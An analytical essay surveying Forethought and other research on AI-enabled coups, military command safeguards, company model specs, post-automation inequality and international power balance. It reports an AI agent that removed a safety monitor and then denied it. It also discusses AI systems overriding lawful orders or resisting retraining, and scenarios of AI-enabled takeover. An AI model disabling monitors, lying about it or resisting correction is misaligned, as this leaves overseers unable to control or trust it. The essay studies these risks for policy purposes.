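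If the system obeys, someone who captures one legal office can use the army. If it refuses, its interpretation of the law overrides that of a legitimate human authority, and whoever trained it would have a lot of influence over what the law means in practice.

The system might avoid this dilemma by checking whether the president has issued a public proclamation. The Insurrection Act requires one before troops deploy, as Torges (2026) notes in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, another Forethought article. A proclamation is much easier to check than the quality of a legal argument, and other people can check it too. This would not help if a president who wanted to stage a coup issued the proclamation.

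In the last scenario, the order is lawful. The whole military is automated, but thousands of officers each command a different part of it. An AI system receives a fully verified order to connect all the parts to one terminal. Whoever held the terminal, including a thief, could then direct the entire armed forces.

If the system obeys, it removes the need for all those officers to cooperate, and the next order could be to carry out a coup. If it refuses, it disobeys its legitimate superiors without any evidence that they mean harm. Following the law doesn't help because, according to Torges, US law does not stop a president from centralising command this way. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* adds that only a few US statutes limit which weapons the military can use, and that none is relevant to AI.

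The terminal is the strongest of the three cases for changing the law. An AI system that refuses lawful orders because it dislikes their long-term effects is making policy without having been elected. It could reasonably raise the alarm and ask for more people to approve the order, but legislators should decide in advance whether such a terminal may exist.

### Can people still control an AI system that refuses?

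People who worry about AI takeover want AI systems to follow instructions and accept correction. Teaching a system to overrule its commander gives a misaligned system a legitimate-looking excuse to disobey. One way to limit this danger is to let the system refuse orders but forbid it to deceive anyone, sabotage anything or resist being shut down. If it refuses wrongly, people can then switch it off and do the job some other way.

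A coup leader could switch off an AI system that refuses to help, or retrain it until it obeys. Davidson lists accepting retraining among the things we want from AI. But if a system accepts retraining from anyone in charge, it can refuse to help a coup only until the coup leader controls the training process. A system that resists retraining has to decide for itself who is legitimate, and misaligned systems would also have reason to resist.

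It seems better to solve this outside the AI system, by ensuring that whoever commands the system cannot retrain it. Torges proposes this as one of several safeguards for military AI.

### What armies could copy from nuclear weapons

Torges describes an army as a network that breaks large orders into smaller ones. An order to "take and hold this island" eventually becomes an instruction to steer a particular ship to a particular place. Soldiers nearly always obey, but in rare cases they can question, delay or refuse an order, which stops a bad one from being passed down automatically.

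Automation removes that protection from the bottom up. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft and follow its directions, replacing human pilots who could have objected. A lead drone could then direct the others, and further AI systems could direct the lead drones, until only one person was left at the top. The US military says its programme for connecting its forces makes them more resilient, because losing one link won't disable the rest. Torges replies that even a network that can survive heavy damage can be commanded by whoever captures its controls.

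Nuclear states already have overwhelming force under the control of a few people, and Torges borrows three kinds of safeguards from them.

**Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Nuclear crews use secret codes to check that an order came from the top of the chain of command. This is harder in an automated force, because an AI system partway down the chain has to write new orders for each ship and sign them itself. If someone hacks that system, its orders will look genuine. The force would therefore have to protect the system's software and signing keys, and vet the people who maintain it.

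**Containment** limits the damage when one part fails. A system below the top level might control the air force or the ground force but never both, and its orders might apply only to a certain area and time. Different companies would supply the AI, so that one hidden flaw couldn't affect every drone. Whoever commands the force couldn't also update its AI, which addresses the retraining problem.

**Soundness of command** is a check on the person at the top. An order might need several independent signatures. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine needed the agreement of three officers to fire a nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Alternatively, AI systems could refuse orders on narrow grounds, such as when an order is clearly illegal or their own sensors show that the target is friendly.

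Commanders have good reason to want integrity of command, because it stops other people from controlling their forces. Most containment measures don't restrict the commander either, although Torges expects disputes where they make a force less integrated. Soundness of command, however, restricts the people who would have to adopt it or at least agree to it, so they tend to resist it.

The history of US nuclear command supports this. A US president can order a nuclear strike alone, even a first strike, which would leave time to consult someone. Every attempt to require a second approval has failed. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. But General John Hyten said publicly that he would refuse an illegal order, and apparently faced no consequences.

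Torges has some hope for rules on using autonomous forces at home, because legislators have a strong interest in not being overthrown. US law already requires both the defence secretary and the attorney general to agree before the military can act in a domestic emergency involving weapons of mass destruction. But a president can dismiss them both, which weakens this check.

He thinks that refusals on narrow grounds are more likely to be adopted than a requirement for several signatures, once AI systems can make these judgements reliably. Such refusals are more predictable, and defence contractors could build them in without waiting for Congress. Today's systems are not reliable enough, and they are easier to fool than people, so an enemy might paralyse an army by making the army's targets look friendly.

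### What companies have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to red lines against mass surveillance and against using its models to reduce participation in civic processes. The red lines do not mention coups, though most coups would cross at least one. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged.

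Users and developers can't override the highest-level rules, but OpenAI writes those rules. The document therefore offers more protection against a customer who wants help with a coup than against OpenAI's leaders, who could change the rules or train a model to ignore them.

The revision makes faithfulness to human intent one of its five core values, and OpenAI wants models to read the Model Spec itself for its intent too. Forethought thinks a similar approach gives too much power to whoever writes the spec. OpenAI adds that a model shouldn't treat its guess about what someone will eventually want as a decision they have already made. Under a new section, models should also support human oversight and report signs that someone has compromised it, which could help expose a plot. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers. The memorandum and terminal cases would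 be much better tests.

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow its rulebook (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before revising the rulebook, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. According to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Good rules offer little protection against a coup if models break them this often.

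Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes closer to what Forethought wants. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Like Forethought, Anthropic reasons that people who seize power this way have always needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, so Claude may refuse but shouldn't fight back. However, the constitution is for models on general release, and armies may well want specialised ones. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

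### What governments have done

Forethought argued in 2025 that contracts were a promising safeguard because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. In early 2026 the US government showed how it could get around that limit. Common Dreams reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to let the Pentagon use its AI however it wanted. He threatened to blacklist the company or use emergency powers to make it adapt its product. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

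A government that dislikes one company's limits can go to a competitor. This creates a tension in Forethought's proposals, because using several suppliers protects against secret loyalties but also makes it easier to find one that will drop its limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent power from concentrating. This argument is more convincing for power held by companies than for power held by their largest customer. Contract terms would hold up better if every leading company insisted on them or a law required them.

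The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments mainly about what happens inside the companies. Such commitments do little to restrain a president, and nonplus estimates that heads of government account for more than half of the risk.

The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. A shared command could make safeguards easier to apply consistently. It is still far from one terminal that controls everything, but it could be a step towards the integration that Torges worries about, depending on who can give it orders and who can update its software.

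ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. A law would be harder to undo than a Pentagon policy, but it would do little to prevent a coup if one officer loyal to the coup's leader could approve every strike. To guard against that, Congress would have to require approval from several people who don't all answer to the president, at least before autonomous forces deploy inside the United States.

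## How could citizens and countries keep bargaining power once AI does the work?

Audits, refusals and divided commands defend against someone who tries to seize power, but they do little for citizens whose government no longer needs them, or for countries that have fallen far behind in AI. Forethought's ideas for these cases are less detailed.

### Advisers for everyone

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes giving ordinary citizens superintelligent AI advisers that could help them keep power distributed. Forethought also wants every branch of government to have the best AI. Officials may fall behind because of procurement rules, privacy worries, or a lack of time to learn which systems to trust. A legislature with outdated AI can hardly supervise a president who has the latest systems. For people already living under autocracy, MacAskill suggests communication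 and planning tools that still work when the regime uses advanced AI for surveillance and censorship.

Good advice only helps people use leverage they already have. A trade union with a brilliant lawyer still needs members who can strike. The communication tools have the same limit, so they would help most before a regime has automated its forces.

Giving everyone an AI adviser could also create problems. In *Can Liberal Democracy Survive AGI?*, a 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, the economist Sam Hammond discussed how AI could overwhelm courts and regulators, much as hackers flood a website with requests. If everyone has an AI lawyer, filing a lawsuit costs almost nothing. He also discussed what happens when a state can enforce its existing laws almost perfectly. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* calls the two dangers the "absent Leviathan", a state that loses authority to private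 groups with powerful AI, and the "despotic Leviathan", a state that has too much power over people and can watch them too closely. Widespread AI advice protects against despotism but could weaken the state.

### Could votes and shares replace the strike?

People could perhaps live on shares in the automated economy instead of wages. The economist Philip Trammell, a guest on Forethought's *Will Automation Cause Runaway Inequality?* (2026), expects ownership to become extremely concentrated unless governments tax it heavily. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, his essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains that machines have so far needed workers. When rich people bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and each worker earned more. Robots that could use the hammers themselves would end this, and nearly all income would then go to the owners.

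About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares. The Gini scale measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. US income before redistribution is at 0.42, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell suggests that after full automation income inequality might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. In practice the rich save more and get better returns, so the gap would keep growing.

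Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, especially on large inheritances. Voters might accept this more easily than today's taxes, because there would be no need to motivate people to work hard with the promise of high earnings. But countries would have to set the tax together, because investors can move capital to countries that tax it less. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors put all their profits into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as its neighbour in around a decade at a 5% return, and in less than a year at a 100% return.

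So wide ownership depends on votes, since only a government that answers to voters has to keep sharing the proceeds. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts the whole scenario because he thinks all-powerful AI and stable property law are incompatible.

Votes carry some weight even when the state doesn't need the voters' work. Pensioners can't strike, but politicians court them anyway, partly because people the state does need would object if it stopped counting pensioners' votes. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that markets and democracy remain the best approach to the far future, and that people who worry about it underestimate how well liberal societies have avoided predicted crises. But the state needed workers and soldiers in all those crises, so that record is weak evidence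 about what happens when it doesn't.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people can demand a say because they could do a lot of damage, as well as because the economy needs them, and that the ability to do damage may stay widespread after automation. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay, though they hope for something much milder. Such a threat is a poor substitute for a strike, which needs many people to agree and ends when they go back to work. One person can release a virus, and nobody can take it back.

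A closer substitute might be an automated government whose AI officials and robot police would lose their authority each year unless an elected legislature renewed it. Withholding that vote would work a little like withholding labour, but only as long as the ruler couldn't remove the time limit.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

Countries could lose bargaining power in a similar way. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and know-how made their workers much more productive. If production no longer needs workers, Trammell expects this catch-up to slow or end. Owning oil or minerals would help only a little at first, since natural resources account for about 5% of the world's income.

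One country could then come to dominate through growth alone. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output and doubles its economy every year, while other countries' economies double every two years. After a little over three years, it produces more than all the others combined.

Space resources could make such a lead permanent. The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and MacAskill worries that whoever takes the resources of space first will keep them. The United States is well placed to do so, having launched more than 84% of the mass sent to space in 2024 and 2025, Parrack reports in *Space weapons could shut others out of space and erode nuclear deterrence* (Forethought, October 2026). If SpaceX's Starship rocket matures, the American share could exceed 99% for several years. Parrack estimates that the US could stop rivals from launching or usefully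 operating anything in orbit with about two dozen platforms in medium orbit and 310–880 interceptors in low orbit. The first generation might cost $4–14 billion.

Nuclear weapons give a country with a weak economy bargaining power because it can deter a stronger one by threatening destruction. Parrack thinks the US would need 74,000–458,000 interceptors to stop a full attack by a major nuclear power. Building them would normally take four to eight years, and rivals could use that time to expand their arsenals or negotiate. If AI let the US automate its factories much faster than anyone else, rivals might have only weeks or months. Their position would weaken as the US built more interceptors, so they would need to bargain early. Still, the US didn't attack the Soviet Union during its four years as the only nuclear power, and Parrack thinks it might not use an advantage in space either.

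### Chips and temporary agreements

MacAskill wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, and he doesn't want any one democracy to get too far ahead of the others.

To keep autocracies behind, MacAskill suggests export controls on chips, better security against the theft of AI models, and not building huge American data centres in autocratic countries. US policy has been less consistent. In December 2025, President Trump said his administration would license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defends looser controls, partly because badly designed ones have often backfired. Its premise that superintelligence isn't imminent has become harder to rely on as AI progress has sped up. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone won't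 prevent China from developing advanced AI. This is probably true, but MacAskill's plan only requires the controls to slow China down.

The other half of MacAskill's plan depends on the chip supply chain, which has essential parts in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Chip factories and their equipment take a long time to build, so these countries could withhold something that the leader can't quickly replace. He suggests that US allies strengthen their position by building more data centres and factories for the most advanced chips. They would have to use this leverage before the leader's AI could design and build replacements.

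MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, as a precedent for institutions that expire unless their members renew them. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade other countries to join the US in the project. Nine years could be far too long during an intelligence explosion, so MacAskill suggests that an agreement could instead expire after AI systems have done a set amount of computation.

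Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for getting countries to join, but a weak one for what happens when the interim period ends. The US could not have used communications satellites to rule the other members if renegotiation had failed, whereas a country that controlled superintelligence could refuse to renegotiate.

MacAskill would delay large-scale claims in space or make them subject to international approval. Countries could agree now to limits that take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Such a promise will seem a small sacrifice while most officials think rapid expansion into space is decades away, but a much larger one to a country that already has nearly all the rockets.

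### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, describes how a research project whose board controls its AGI could come to rule the world. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a competing system. Everyone else would then have only as much power as the project chose to give back. This outcome is more likely if AI progress is very fast and lasts a long time, and if the project doesn't need outside suppliers.

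A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government can stop it. MacAskill and Hadshar still weakly prefer a project led by governments. An AGI that obeys a chief executive could make that person a dictator, and even a board that kept control would answer to a small group of shareholders. The two researchers also expect the government to step in anyway, and a project it took over in a hurry would probably have no foreign partners.

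Their preference fits badly with nonplus's view that heads of government pose most of the risk. Putting AGI under a single government would give it to someone who already commands an army. The proposal makes much more sense if several democracies share control, because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. MacAskill and Hadshar also recommend shared control.

One proposal would give each country a fixed share of the votes. If every person had one vote, a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. If every country had one vote, people in about a hundred smaller countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power as an American. Fixed shares avoid both problems but could become very unfair as populations change.

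Autocracies would have little or no formal say, though they would get major benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. But a dozen or so governments would cast the votes, so the coalition might include few independent views despite representing so many people.

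### A wide lead protects against rivals and endangers everyone else

A wide lead would help democracies avoid being overtaken by an autocracy, and MacAskill thinks it would also give them time to pause at dangerous moments, or keep people involved in decisions, without falling behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the US and its allies must stay ahead because AI will soon make repression possible on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that hold back Chinese competitors.

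Parrack estimated in October 2026 that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, close to the tenfold lead given in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). The gap in new production is wider. In testimony to the US Senate in June 2026, Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the US in 2026.

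A country can have far more chips than its rival without having much better AI. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as level with the G7 and its partners in AI models and ahead in energy, though far behind in chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an older forecast, gave the US five times China's computing power but put China only three to six months behind, partly because China could concentrate its chips in one project.

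American companies could pool their chips too. MacAskill estimates that this would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs, but he advises against doing it once an intelligence explosion has begun. If the US kept power divided by not pooling its chips, while China pooled all of its own, his estimate implies that a ninefold national lead would shrink to a threefold lead for the largest American project.

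A country that pooled its chips to stay ahead would risk someone inside it seizing power. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls superintelligence can defeat any opposition, so the default result is a global dictatorship even if a democracy builds it first. For example, the head of a US military research programme might seize power, and nobody else would be able to stop them.

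MacAskill accepts that a leading democracy could become an autocracy. He would therefore support one country taking the lead only if power were spread within it, for instance across several companies, and it had strong protections against a takeover. Otherwise he wants a coalition of democracies that balance each other, or a project that includes the whole world. The coalition seems the most promising, since a president might remove a single country's protections and a global project would need the US and China to trust each other. But joining a coalition would require the US to give up sole control while it was ahead.

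Some ways of slowing down wouldn't need a dominant leader. MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the US and China would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because they could lose their positions. The two countries could agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year, and each could check whether the other was complying. Software is harder to regulate, and a country that broke an agreement might get far ahead quickly.

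### Is a certain 80% better than an 80% chance of everything?

MacAskill argues that the US should want to share anyway. In his view, having 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. But the expected share is 80% either way. Sharing is better only if each extra slice is worth less than the one before, and how much better depends on how quickly the value falls. Here the whole pie has a value of 1:

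| How value depends on the share | Value of a certain 80% | Value of an 80% chance of everything | Smallest certain share worth accepting instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to it | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% |
| As its square root | 0.89 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Levels off early, so that 1% of the pie is worth about half as much as all of it | 1.00 | 0.80 | 4% |

The bottom row is closest to what MacAskill has in mind. If a small share of enormous wealth would give a country nearly everything it wants, it should give up a lot to avoid ending up with nothing. Losing the race might also mean war or foreign rule, which would be worse than getting nothing and makes a deal even more attractive.

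Some people's wants don't level off, however. A utilitarian always has a use for more galaxies, and a ruler who wants to dominate others cares about relative power, which can't grow for everyone at once. The leading country may also think its chance of winning is better than 80%. If the value it places on resources grows with their square root, it should refuse a guaranteed 80% of them when it thinks its chance of getting everything is above about 89%. So a wide lead puts the US in a better position to make an offer but gives it less reason to do so.

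China would have to believe the offer too. MacAskill imagines China letting the US go through the intelligence explosion alone in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee of its sovereignty. He calls this "a hard ask". Inspectors could track chips and researchers beforehand, but that wouldn't prove the US would share the benefits later, when China might have no way to punish it for breaking its promise. MacAskill thinks a coalition might make more credible promises than the US alone. But a promise that reassures China would have to be very hard to revoke, which conflicts with his preference for temporary agreements.

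A joint project would also give someone who wanted to take over the world a single target to capture. Because of this risk, MacAskill wants power balanced within the project. Excluded countries might attack the project, steal its models, or cut corners on safety to catch up, so he and Hadshar want to offer them benefits and assurances early.

MacAskill also warns that some of his proposals could feed an arms race, and he expects many to be "misguided or even net-negative". Speeding up AI development in democracies seems the most likely to backfire. It widens the democracies' lead only if rivals don't speed up in response, and it leaves everyone less time to prepare.
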